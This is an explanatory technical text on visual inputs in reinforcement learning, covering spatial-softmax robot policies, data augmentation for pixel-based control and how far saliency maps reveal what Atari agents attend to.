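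The last of three convolutional layers outputs 32 channels of 109 by 109 positions. Flattening them would give 380,192 numbers, and connecting these to the 40 units of the next layer would take 15.2 million weights. Levine and colleagues instead reduced each channel to a single point in the image, using an operation called a *spatial softmax*. The first step turns the responses a of channel c into weights s that are positive and add up to 1:

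s(c, i, j) = exp(a(c, i, j)) / sum of exp(a(c, i′, j′)) over all positions (i′, j′)

The second step uses these weights to average the image coordinates of all positions:

x(c) = sum of s(c, i, j) × x(i, j)

y(c) = sum of s(c, i, j) × y(i, j)

For example, a channel on a 3 by 3 grid might respond strongly at two neighbouring positions on the right:

```
Responses       exp(response)            Weights

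0  0  4         1.0   1.0   54.6         0.012  0.012  0.668
0  0  3         1.0   1.0   20.1         0.012  0.012  0.246
0  0  0         1.0   1.0    1.0         0.012  0.012  0.012
```

The exponentials add up to 81.7. Column 3 has a total weight of 0.927 and the other two columns have 0.037 each, so x = 1 × 0.037 + 2 × 0.037 + 3 × 0.927 = 2.89. The same calculation for the rows, counted from the top, gives y = 1.34. The point lies between the two strong responses and closer to the stronger one, so it can locate an object more precisely than the grid spacing allows.

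The exponential also suppresses weak responses. A response of 4 gets about 20 times the weight of a response of 1, so an object that only slightly resembles the target barely moves the point. But if the channel responds with 4 in both the top right and bottom left corners, the average is (2, 2), the centre of the grid, where there is nothing. A channel with no response anywhere also gives (2, 2). Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes each feature is always visible and appears only once.

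Because x and y are image coordinates, a person can draw each channel's output as a dot on the camera picture. All the visual information that reaches the motor layers passes through these 32 dots, or 64 numbers. In the trained policies, the dots lay on the robot's own arm and gripper and on the target objects, including the left pole of the clothes rack and the left corners of the cube. In the bottle task, none lay on a second bottle in the background that hadn't been there during training. The dots show an auditor where to look in the image, but not which visual detail each channel responds to or how the motor layers use the coordinates.

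The feature points also made the network more accurate. In a test of how well networks located the cube, the average error was 1.30 cm with feature points and 4.75 cm with a fully connected layer on the flattened channels. Adding max pooling to the flattened version reduced its error to 3.71 cm. Keeping the softmax but replacing the averaging step with learned weights gave an error of 2.59 cm. The convolutional layers hold about 86,000 of the policy's 92,000 parameters, whereas nearly all the weights in the 2015 Atari network come after its convolutional layers.

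### Known positions in training, images afterwards

During training, the robot used information that the final policy didn't receive. It usually held the target object in its left gripper, so it could calculate the object's position from its joint angles. For each of several positions, a simple controller practised the task with the right arm. This controller received the full state, including the target's position, and its action at each time step was a linear function of that state plus noise. It learned to reduce a cost, the opposite of a reward, which was low when the hand was close to where it should be.

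The camera recorded these trials, and the convolutional network learned to reproduce the controllers' actions from the images and joint readings. The method, called guided policy search, then adjusted the controllers to reduce the cost while keeping their actions close to the network's, and repeated both steps. Imitation alone would have been fragile, because a small error can take the arm into situations the training data don't cover, where the network makes larger errors.

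Levine and colleagues shortened the training by starting the first layer with filters from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and by pretraining the convolutional layers to predict the target's position from about 1,000 images. They also covered the left arm with cloth, because the network could have learned to locate the object from the appearance of the arm that held it, which would have failed once the object stood on a table.

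Each policy took three to four hours to train, most of it computation. The robot needed between 156 and 288 trials of five seconds each, depending on the task.

Levine and colleagues compared the full method with two versions whose vision layers learned only to locate the target and then stayed fixed. One passed the feature points to the motor layers, and the other passed only the predicted position of the target. Each cell below gives the success rate in per cent at training positions, at new positions, and among visual distractors such as clutter. The hammer tests at new positions also included new grasps.

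| Task | Vision trained with control | Fixed vision, feature points | Fixed vision, predicted position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 100 / 100 / 100 | 88.9 / 87.5 / 83.3 | 55.6 / 58.3 / 66.7 |
| Shape-sorting cube | 96.3 / 91.7 / 87.5 | 70.4 / 83.3 / 40 | 0 / 0 / not tested |
| Toy hammer | 91.1 / 86.7 / 78.3 | 62.2 / 75.0 / 53.3 | 8.9 / 18.3 / not tested |
| Bottle cap | 88.9 / 83.3 / 62.5 | 55.6 / 58.3 / 27.5 | not reported |

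Training vision and control together gave the best result in every test, although each rate comes from 12 to 60 trials, so small differences mean little. The jointly trained network also placed more feature points on the target and the arm, and fewer on the background, than the network trained only to locate the target.

The version that receives a predicted position is in effect a feature-based policy whose named inputs come from a vision system. It is the easiest of the three to audit, because a person can compare the predicted position with the real one, but it performed worst. Its predictions were off by about a centimetre, while many of the tasks tolerate errors of only a few millimetres. The simple controllers learned quickly from accurate positions, so the poor performance came from the prediction errors rather than the use of named inputs.

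The jointly trained policies tended to fail when the backdrop changed drastically or when other objects touched or covered the target.

### The same algorithm with joint states and with pixels

The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated bodies with tasks such as running, swinging up a pole or catching a ball in a cup, each scored out of 1,000. A policy for the two-legged "walker" can receive either 24 quantities, including joint positions and velocities, or three stacked colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, a total of 63,504 numbers. The physics and the reward are the same in both cases, so the suite allows a direct comparison of feature-based and pixel-based learning.

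The usual algorithm for this comparison is *soft actor-critic* (SAC). The Atari network compares the Q estimates of all actions and picks the highest, which is impossible when each joint can take any value in a range. SAC therefore trains two networks. The *critic* estimates Q for a given situation and action, and the *actor*, which is the policy, learns to choose actions with high Q estimates. A bonus for randomness keeps the actor exploring. Like DQN, SAC uses experience replay.

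*Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared SAC trained on joint states with SAC trained on pixels. After 1,000 episodes of walking, SAC scored 974 from joint states and 33 from pixels. On a reaching task, it scored 953 from joint states and 121 from pixels. The gap was smaller for swinging up a pole, where it scored 860 from joint states and 758 from pixels.

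The stacked frames show both posture and motion, so the performance shortfall comes mostly from the difficulty of learning to extract this information. SAC has to train millions of weights from a reward that is often close to zero early on, when the body mostly twitches on the ground.

Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, found that SAC scored lower with larger encoders. They tested five published encoders with between 220,000 and 2.4 million parameters, including the 2015 Atari design and Impala. Impala's extra depth had helped on Atari, where experience was plentiful, but here the agents had only tens or hundreds of thousands of steps.

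### Extra losses for the encoder

One remedy gives the encoder a second task that doesn't depend on reward. Yarats and colleagues added a *decoder*, a network trained to redraw the input frames from the encoder's 50 output numbers. A *reconstruction loss* measures the difference between the original and redrawn images. Every stored image provides a training signal, even if the agent earned no reward at that moment. They called the combination SAC+AE, where AE stands for "autoencoder", an encoder and decoder trained together.

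Earlier attempts at this had been unstable, and Yarats and colleagues found two causes. A popular type of autoencoder adds random noise to the encoder's output, which disturbed the critic. The actor's updates also caused problems when they reached the encoder, because the actor and critic share its convolutional layers and each such update changed the critic used to evaluate the actor. The final version uses an encoder without noise, and only the critic and reconstruction losses update the shared layers.

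To check what the encoder had learned, they held it fixed and fitted a linear formula that predicts the simulated cheetah's joint positions and velocities from the encoder's output. The predictions closely matched the true values for SAC+AE and were much less accurate for plain pixel SAC. An auditor can use the same technique to recover named quantities from a pixel-based policy if their true values are available for fitting. A successful prediction shows that the encoder's output contains a quantity, but the policy may not use it.

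Reconstruction counts every pixel, including the floor and sky. *Contrastive* losses avoid redrawing the image. Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, start with a batch of stored frame stacks, each 100 by 100 pixels, and cut two random 84 by 84 windows from every stack. All frames in a stack get the same crop, so motion remains visible. The encoder turns the first window into a list of numbers, the *query*, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder turns the second into a *key*. The loss is low if each query resembles the key from its own stack more than the keys from the others:

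loss = −log( exp(similarity to own key) / sum of exp(similarity to each key) )

If the similarity is 2 for the query's own key and 0 for three others, the fraction is 7.39/10.39 = 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. Raising the first similarity to 4 reduces the loss to 0.05. The encoder thus learns to keep the information that distinguishes one moment from another, which in this suite is mainly the body's pose.

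The useful information may fit into very few channels. *Tiny, On-Device Decision Makers with the MiniConv Library* (Purves, 2024) replaced a standard image encoder with one that outputs only four channels. On a walking task from a different benchmark, the final score was 3,360 with four channels and 3,296 with the standard encoder. On a hopping task, the scores were 2,360 and 2,240. Purves ran each condition only once, so the results show that a tiny encoder can be competitive, but not which design is better. Four small maps are also far easier for a person to view side by side than 32 or 64.

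### Shifting the image by a few pixels

CURL uses random crops to create its pairs of windows. Two teams found at about the same time that the crops alone, without the contrastive loss, were enough. Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, call their method RAD, and Kostrikov and colleagues call theirs DrQ. Changing training images in ways that shouldn't affect the right answer is known as *data augmentation*. DrQ shifts each image as follows:

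1. Take a stack of 84 by 84 frames from the stored experience.
2. Add a border of 4 pixels on every side by repeating the edge pixels, which makes the frames 92 by 92.
3. Cut out an 84 by 84 window at a random position. The picture has now moved by up to 4 pixels horizontally and vertically.
4. Use the shifted frames for the update, and draw a new shift the next time the same stack comes up.

The agent sees unshifted images while it acts. DrQ also averages the critic's estimates over two random shifts. The target for an update becomes

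target = reward + γ × average of Q over K shifted copies of the next image

with K = 2, and the method averages the loss over two shifted copies of the current image. With one copy of each, DrQ is essentially the same as RAD.

The table gives mean scores after 500,000 simulator steps. The DrQ column comes from Kostrikov and colleagues and the others from Laskin and colleagues.

| Task | SAC, pixels | SAC+AE | CURL | RAD | DrQ | SAC, joint states |
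|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, spin | 192 | 884 | 926 | 947 | 938 | 923 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 419 | 735 | 845 | 863 | 868 | 848 |
| Reacher, easy | 145 | 627 | 929 | 955 | 942 | 923 |
| Cheetah, run | 197 | 550 | 518 | 728 | 660 | 795 |
| Walker, walk | 42 | 847 | 902 | 918 | 921 | 948 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 312 | 794 | 959 | 974 | 963 | 974 |

With image shifts, learning from pixels almost caught up with learning from joint states, and the five encoders of different sizes performed about equally well. The comparison between pixels and joint states is less clear early in training. After 100,000 steps on the walking task, Laskin and colleagues report scores of 504 for RAD and 891 for SAC from joint states. Kostrikov and colleagues report 612 for DrQ and 604 for SAC from joint states, the latter with a standard deviation of 317, so even SAC from joint states varied a lot between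 runs and papers.

Yarats, Fergus and colleagues (2021) improved the method further with DrQ-v2, described in *Mastering Visual Continuous Control*. DrQ-v2 replaces SAC with a simpler actor-critic algorithm called DDPG, adds up the actual rewards from several steps before relying on the critic's estimate, and reduces random exploration over time. It also blurs the shifted image slightly by averaging neighbouring pixels. DrQ-v2 was the first method to make a simulated humanoid walk from pixels alone without learning a model of the environment. Training took about eight hours on a single GPU for most tasks.

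Learning isn't always easy even from a short list of named inputs, and augmentation helps feature-based policies as well. Laskin and colleagues multiplied joint states by random factors during training, which raised the average score on a different walking task from −383 to 806, although both figures varied widely between runs.

### Why small shifts help

Shifts may help because they teach the network to ignore the exact position of the body in the image, and Laskin and colleagues found some support for this. A random crop both moves the picture and hides part of it. When they tested the two effects separately, moving the picture produced nearly all the benefit. They also mapped where the last convolutional layer responded. Without augmentation, the walker network's responses were concentrated on the forward knee, while with random crops they followed the outline of the whole body. These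 maps show where the encoder is active, but the action doesn't necessarily depend on those areas.

In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022) doubted this explanation because the camera in these tasks keeps a fixed position relative to the body. A trained policy never receives shifted images, so tolerance to shifts should help little. When they trained DrQ-v2 on the running cheetah with shifts for 500,000 steps and then switched the shifts off, performance improved slightly. An agent trained without shifts from the start made no consistent progress, so the shifts must solve a problem that arises early in training.

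Cetin and colleagues attribute the problem to the encoder memorizing the critic's own mistakes. The critic's targets include its own Q estimates for the next situation, which are random at the start of training. Suppose two almost identical images lead to situations that the critic rates at 0.3 and −0.2. With zero reward and γ = 0.99, the images' targets are 0.297 and −0.198. A flexible encoder can use a tiny pixel difference to tell the images apart, which lets the critic fit both targets. The loss falls even though the critic has learned nothing about reward, and its new estimates are then used to compute the next targets.

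To test this, they collected 15,000 steps of random cheetah movement and trained critics on this fixed dataset. They then trained a policy against each finished critic. The best episode in the data had a return of 10.8.

| Critic trained with | Return of the resulting policy |
|---|---|
| Images with shifts | 86.5 |
| Images without shifts | 9.2 |
| Joint states | 79.1 |
| Images, encoder fixed at random initial weights | 43.6 |
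| Images, encoder fixed after training with shifts | 77.6 |
| Images without shifts, rewards rescaled | 38.6 |
| Images without shifts, ten-step returns | 36.5 |

The critic without shifts had one-tenth the loss of the critic with shifts, yet it led to a far worse policy. Its estimates matched its own targets almost perfectly but were poor predictions of the true returns. An untrained encoder did better than one trained without shifts, which is strong evidence that the training itself harmed performance. Strengthening the reward signal, as in the last two rows, also helped.

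Cetin and colleagues traced the effect to the feature maps. Without shifts, values varied erratically between neighbouring positions in a channel, and the encoder's output was 2.85 times more sensitive to small changes in the image. Random shifts smooth each update by spreading it over neighbouring positions. The team then built a layer that does this smoothing directly and adjusts its strength during training. With this layer and no augmentation, their agent outperformed earlier methods on the Control Suite, so smoothing can apparently replace the shifts.

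Another explanation involves *plasticity*, a network's ability to keep learning as its targets change. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combined augmentation with periodic resets of part of the network, which are known to restore plasticity. The resets showed that agents trained without augmentation had clearly lost plasticity. The two explanations are compatible, since fitting early noise may make it harder for a network to learn something else later.

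Erratic feature maps also make a policy harder to inspect, whichever account is right. A channel whose response changes sharply from one position to the next doesn't mark a recognizable object, and its saliency map is likely to look like noise.

### Changed backgrounds, colours and camera angles

The standard Control Suite keeps the camera view, lighting and background constant. Everything that changes in the image matters for the task, so a policy never has to learn to ignore irrelevant changes. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds random object colours, video backgrounds and camera movements, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaves the physics unchanged.

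The first tests used policies trained without distractions. The best methods lost half their score at a colour change of 0.6 and a camera change of 0.2, which lets the viewpoint swing by up to 18 degrees in each direction. Backgrounds did the most harm. A faint video, blended in at less than a tenth of full strength, was enough to halve the score.

Training with distractions helped mainly with new backgrounds and made almost no difference for colours. Performance on unseen background videos rose with the number of training videos, then levelled off.

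Stone and colleagues also combined all three distractions, in training as well as testing. The table shows average scores over six tasks when the distractions stayed constant within an episode. QT-Opt is a Q-learning method developed for robot grasping. Both methods used random crops.

| Method | No distractions | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with crops | 836 | 182 | 113 |
| QT-Opt with crops | 820 | 317 | 165 |

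The easy setting used only four background videos and a tenth of the colour and camera range. The two methods scored about the same on the original benchmark, but QT-Opt scored much higher with easy distractions, so the original scores didn't predict which method would perform better with distractions.

The distractions also lowered scores more in combination than their separate effects would suggest. In the medium setting with moving distractions, SAC with crops kept 45% of its score with camera changes alone, 71% with colour changes alone and 81% with background changes alone. If these effects were independent, it would have kept 26% with all three combined, but it kept only 11%. In this setting, the methods did barely better than in a "blind" test that Stone and colleagues ran with the camera turned away from the body. An auditor who tests one change at a time can therefore overestimate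 how well a policy will handle several at once.

A policy that receives joint angles from sensors isn't affected by a new wall colour, because the machine measures those angles without a camera. But if the policy receives the position of a cup or bottle from a vision system, such visual changes can make that position inaccurate.

Later work mostly tries to include the expected disturbances in the augmentation. Random overlay blends each frame with an unrelated photograph, which *Dream to Generalize* (2025) draws from a collection of 1.8 million scenes. Random convolution passes the frame through a filter with random weights, which changes its colours. On a related benchmark, *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that random convolution worked better against changed colours and random overlay worked better against video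 backgrounds. Each augmentation protects mainly against the kind of change it imitates, so an auditor can use a policy's list of augmentations as a first guess at the changes the policy will tolerate.

Strong augmentation can also make training unstable, as *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. An earlier method, SVEA, trains the actor only on unaltered images and relies on the encoder it shares with the critic to make the actor robust. This works if the encoder's output becomes completely insensitive to the augmentation. The 2024 paper's method, SADA, is meant to avoid that assumption.

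### Real robots with a person in the loop

Other real robots have long needed far more practice than Levine's arm. Srinivas and colleagues point to a 2018 grasping project in which a group of robot arms collected data for several months. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, the best-known recent attempt to shorten this practice. A person first demonstrates the task and later takes over briefly when the robot goes wrong. HIL-SERL learns from the stored demonstrations and corrections with an algorithm that reuses past experience. The corrections guide the search for good actions, as controllers given the object positions did for Levine's robot.

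*ReF-HIL* (2026) used HIL-SERL as a baseline on a UR5e industrial arm. The five tasks included precision assembly and handling deformable objects, and training on each began with 20 successful demonstrations. The robot then practised while a person corrected it with a SpaceMouse, a controller that can be pushed and twisted in any direction. Some successes during training may have depended on these corrections, so the study counted autonomous successes and human interventions separately. It also tested the final policies of its own variants without human help.

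Other projects apply the same idea to vision-language-action models, the pretrained robot policies from the end of the previous section. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) reviews this work and notes that it doesn't explicitly address visual robustness. High success at one workbench may therefore be weak evidence of success at another with different lighting or camera position.

*How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026) tested the robustness of two such models on simulated tasks after further training with PPO. The model π0.5 succeeded in 93.2% of attempts under the original conditions, but averaged 73.9% across five kinds of altered conditions and 45.7% with a changed camera viewpoint. Random shifts of up to 10 pixels, applied only to the critic's images, raised the average to 78.9% and the viewpoint result to 57.7%. For the second model, GR00T N1.5, shifts raised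 the average from 66.0% to 76.0% and the viewpoint result from 39.4% to 58.8%.

Overlay worked better than shifts for π0.5, at 81.7%, but worse for GR00T N1.5. Combining the two was worse than shifts alone for both models. Even with shifts, both models failed in more than 40% of attempts when the camera moved, although they were pretrained on far more varied images than those used to train any Control Suite agent.

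## What Atari agents attend to, and how far heat maps can be trusted

When a policy fails because someone moved the camera or changed a colour, the usual way to find out which parts of the image it was using is a saliency map. Researchers have studied these maps most closely on Atari agents, where anyone can recognize the objects on the screen. Saying that an agent "attends to" the ball means only that the network's output depends measurably on that part of the image.

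### From gradients to blurs

The simplest saliency map uses backpropagation to find how much a slight change in each pixel, instead of each weight, would change an output:

saliency of pixel i = size of (change in output / small change in pixel i)

If the score for "up" were 2 × pixel A + 0.1 × pixel B, the saliency would be 2 for pixel A and 0.1 for pixel B. One backward pass computes the saliency of every pixel.

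These gradient maps, also called Jacobian maps, are often hard to interpret. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, argue that the gradient can favour changes without any visual meaning, such as a scatter of specks that the game would never draw. They proposed blurring one small region at a time and measuring how far the output moves. The altered frame is

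Φ(I, i, j) = I × (1 − M) + A × M

Here, I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that peaks at position (i, j) and fades out over roughly 10 pixels. Multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the frame is blurred around (i, j) and unchanged elsewhere.

The blur removes more information from small objects than from large ones. Its standard deviation is 3 pixels, which dims a single bright pixel to about 2% of its original brightness. A one-pixel ball practically disappears, while a broad wall only gets softer edges.

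The saliency of a position for the policy is

S(i, j) = ½ × sum over all actions of (score with the original frame − score with the altered frame)²

The last layer converts the scores, called logits, into action probabilities. If the scores for up, stay and down change from (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) to (1.0, 0.5, 0.0), then S = ½ × (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. Applying the same formula to the value estimate gives a second map, which estimates what matters for the predicted return. Greydanus and colleagues computed S at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs of the network per map for their 80 by 80 frames.

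"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" computes its heat maps from logits, the action scores before softmax, because these gave sharper maps than probabilities did, but logits can mislead. The map's brightness at a spot is S, half the sum of the squared changes in the logits when that spot is blurred. If a blur raises all three logits of an agent with three actions by 1, S is 1.5, yet the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between logits. A bright spot therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent would act differently if that spot were blurred.

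### Paddles, tunnels and ghosts

Greydanus and colleagues applied the method to agents trained with A3C. Each agent received one frame at a time and used an LSTM for memory. The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. The researchers first thought, from watching it play, that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top.

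The saliency maps, however, suggested that as the ball approached, the agent attended to its own paddle and little else, not even the ball. After the winning shot, when neither paddle could affect the point any more, saliency centred on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the ball and the opponent behaved deterministically, which would mean it had overfitted to one opponent.

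Low saliency on the ball could mean that the agent memorized a routine, but it could also mean that the agent tracks the ball well. The blur alters only the newest frame, while the LSTM still holds information from earlier ones. Since the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, an agent with memory could follow it well even if one frame hid it. Only a change in the ball's path or the opponent's behaviour could distinguish the two explanations. Other researchers later ran such experiments and found Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle, as the next section describes.

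In Breakout, the value map was fairly inactive until the far left of the wall lit up, which the researchers describe as happening over a single frame. That area stayed salient until the agent finished tunneling through it. They had expected the tunnel site to be salient from early in the game. In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted one alien before the agent fired at it, and the value map highlighted the same alien shortly before the hit. The researchers took this as evidence that the agent aimed at individual targets rather than spraying shots at dense groups.

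The maps were also useful for studying agents that played badly. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents attended to the corridors, whose appearance changes as the player eats the dots, but not to the ghosts. This led the team to check the reward, and they found that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent attended to distant mountains but not to the car it was about to hit.

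### A shortcut planted on purpose

For most agents, nobody knows in advance what the correct saliency map would look like, so Greydanus and colleagues built agents for which they did know. They encoded the most likely action of a strong "expert" agent as a row of "hint pixels" at the top of each frame. One group of agents learned to imitate the expert from these frames. A control group learned from frames with random hint pixels, so it had to use the game itself.

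After three million frames, all agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the agents with informative hints from the control agents by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested, with the first group attending to the hint pixels and the control agents attending to the game.

The team then showed 31 students videos of one overfit agent and one control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The students judged which agent had the more robust strategy:

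| | Overfit agent | Control agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| Video with saliency map | 25.8% | 58.1% | 16.1% |

After students saw the heat maps, the number who chose the overfit agent fell from 15 to 8, a quarter of the group. 67.7% also correctly named the hint pixels, which gave away the answers, as that agent's main source of information. But the same students had seen the plain videos first, and no comparison group watched plain videos twice, so some may have changed their answers for other reasons.

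The planted shortcut was also easy to spot because it sat at the edge of the screen, where nothing else mattered. A heat map is less helpful if the shortcut and the proper cue belong to the same object. For example, a bright spot on an enemy doesn't show whether the policy uses the enemy's position, its colour or the time it usually appears.

### Forty-six claims, three experiments

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how often researchers had tested their interpretations of saliency maps. They reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about Atari agents, with 46 such claims in total. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Eight of the 46 were from Greydanus and colleagues, including their interpretation of the Pong agent, and none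 of those eight came with further experimental evidence.

Some claims would be difficult to test. One was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could refute that. The researchers tested three claims, including one that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized its routes. They placed an extra pellet right beside a route the agent knew, and the agent went past without eating it.

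Atrey and colleagues recommend that every claim based on a heat map state which object is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour should result. In Breakout, one such claim would be that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognize a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore steers the ball towards the tunnel. An experimenter can test this by moving the tunnel and checking whether the agent steers the ball towards its new position.

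### Changing the picture and changing the game

Moving a tunnel is a different test from blurring one because it changes the game's internal state, which includes the position of every object, the bricks still standing and the score. An Atari game draws each picture from this state, and a saliency method alters only the finished picture.

Blurring out the ball in the middle of a rally gives the network a picture that the game would not have drawn, because the ball is still in play. The network never trained on such pictures, so its output may change because it has lost information it needs or because it is reacting to an unfamiliar smudge. Blurring also can't separate the different facts that a group of pixels conveys. For example, a blur over the left end of the Breakout wall affects the tunnel, the bricks next to it and the edge of the wall at the same time.

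When an experimenter moves the ball in the game's state, the game redraws the whole picture consistently. Play can then continue, so the experimenter can see whether the agent's behaviour changes as well as its scores. But Atrey and colleagues warn against "fat-hand" interventions, which alter more than the experimenter intended. For example, teleporting the player to a new position also changes its distance from every enemy.

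Atrey and colleagues ran their own tests in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets the experimenter control the game state. The agents used the 2015 Atari network and learned with A2C, a close relative of A3C. They first tested the Breakout tunnel, which was strongly salient in an ordinary frame. If the agent recognizes tunnels, a tunnel should remain salient wherever it is. When they mirrored the wall so that the tunnel appeared on the other side, the saliency pattern didn't move with it, even if they mirrored the ball and paddle too. When they slid the wall sideways, the tunnel's saliency became weaker towards the left and stronger towards the right.

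The saliency therefore depended on where the tunnel was. This is good evidence that the agent could not recognize tunnels in general, but it may still have aimed at the tunnel in its usual place. The test measured saliency, not whether the agent sent the ball into the mirrored tunnel.

The second test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, although a person wouldn't need it to play. Because the game is deterministic, the agent might have used the score to tell how far along a memorized route it was. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways while the game ran normally. They reset it to 0 every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000.

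The agent earned less reward under these changes, by varying amounts, and typically died earlier, so the saliency map had highlighted something the policy used. But the score's saliency over time was nearly the same whether a change did a lot of harm or a little. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between −0.10 and 0.29 for the three kinds of map tested. An auditor could learn from the map that the score mattered, but not how the agent used it or which changes to the display would do the most harm.

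The third test checked whether enemies in Amidar became more salient as they came closer, as the maps seemed to show. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, maps made with the blur method showed a weak tendency in this direction, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, which suggests that distance itself had little or no effect on saliency. An auditor who relied on the maps alone might have concluded that the agent watches for nearby enemies.

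From these results they conclude that saliency maps are good for finding hypotheses but can't confirm them.

### Adding up saliency by object

Later work tried to make saliency measurable and to test it against behaviour. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replace the heat map with one number per object:

attention to an object = average over test images of (sum of saliency over the object's pixels)

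These numbers are shares of the network's attention, so a network might have 30% on the ball and 10% on the paddle. The 50 images stay the same throughout training, so any change in the shares comes from the network's weights.

Their main saliency method is *layer-wise relevance propagation*. It starts with the output and passes relevance back through the network, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit with relevance 8 received contributions of 3 and 1, its inputs get 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels. Beylier and colleagues repeated the main Atari and Pong analyses with two gradient-based methods and the blur method.

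Researchers trained agents with four algorithms on four Atari games, using the same network architecture throughout. DQN and QR-DQN, a variant that predicts a distribution of returns, learn from stored experience, while A2C and PPO learn from recent play. In Breakout, agents trained with all four algorithms at first shifted attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before their scores improved noticeably. Later, the DQN and QR-DQN agents turned back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of their attention, compared with about 20% for the A2C and PPO agents.

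The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and let the agents play. They measured the result as

relative change = (reward with new colours − normal reward) / normal reward

For DQN and QR-DQN, the change in reward approached −1 during training, an almost complete loss. For A2C and PPO, it stayed around 0. In a control test, recolouring the score display and the wall above it, which cover a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any agent.

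This experiment tested a prediction based on saliency, a step missing from most of the 46 claims. The saliency measurements predicted which agents would fail, and those agents did fail when the game was changed without altering its rules. Their ordinary scores did not predict this. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached about 400 points, and only DQN scored lower, at around 200.

Relying on the bricks' appearance is a shortcut here, since a brick of another colour behaves the same way. Beylier and colleagues suspected that experience replay was partly responsible, because it lets an agent train many times on the same rare brick patterns. They varied the number of stored experiences from 100 to a million. Attention to the bricks rose to about 60% with large stores but stayed closer to the level of A2C and PPO with small ones. DQN agents with smaller stores also coped better with recoloured bricks.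 The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and there were only three agents per setting, so replay is probably not the whole explanation.

### Two balls, and an arm that felt its way

Experimenters can't vary the reward in Atari games while keeping the picture the same, so Beylier and colleagues wrote their own versions of Pong. In one version, a second ball bounces without affecting the reward. In another, the agent gains a point each time it hits the second ball and loses one each time it misses.

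The agents' attention depended on which balls earned rewards. They attended mostly to the first ball when only that one did, and mostly to the second when both did. To test whether the agents' behaviour matched their attention, the researchers gave each agent 100 trials in which it could reach either ball but not both. The agents usually went for the ball they had attended to more. Swapping the colours of the balls in training made no difference. Agents for which the second ball earned nothing still gave it some attention and sometimes went after it.

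In the single-ball version, agents concentrated on the ball, unlike the Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues, which hardly attended to it. The single-ball agents took four stacked frames as input and had no LSTM, and the ball set off in a random direction so that they couldn't memorize a sequence of moves. Paying little attention to the ball may therefore be specific to agents with memory in a predictable game.

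The last study used a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The policy received both camera images and named quantities such as joint angles. In one task, the colour of a display indicated which of four buttons to press. Agents attended more to the body's own signals than to the camera. The buttons never moved, so once an agent had read the colour, it could use the body's signals to find the right button. In a second task, parking a remote-controlled car with a joystick, attention moved from the joint signals to the camera as the agent went from reaching the joystick to steering the car.

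Beylier and colleagues suspected that the button-pressing agents had overfitted to the buttons' fixed positions, so they trained ten more agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm. Those agents attended more to the buttons in the image. The difference was statistically significant when measured with relevance propagation (p = 0.009). Gradient saliency showed a difference in the same direction, but the test was inconclusive.

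This evidence is weaker than the Breakout result. The agents with moving buttons scored −4.5, against 76.4 for those with fixed buttons, so their attention may reflect a task they had not mastered. A more direct test would move the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones. Still, the case shows that named inputs don't prevent shortcuts. Joint angles are accurate and easy to interpret, but a policy can still use them to avoid attending to the button it is supposed to press.

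### The need for object labels

Summing saliency by object requires knowing which pixels belong to which object. For Atari, Beylier and colleagues read the positions of moving objects from the console's memory, using a published list of what the bytes mean. In their own version of Pong, they could identify objects by colour. Images from a robot's camera don't come with this information, so someone has to label the objects or run segmentation software first. This step is unnecessary for named inputs such as joint angles.

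The labels also limit what the method can find. If a policy responds to the distance between ball and paddle, or to the ball's speed, that dependence can't be assigned to a single object. An object's size also affects the result, since doubling the ball's diameter in the custom Pong raised its share of attention even in untrained networks. A figure such as 60% for the bricks therefore means little by itself, and it is more useful to compare networks tested on the same images.

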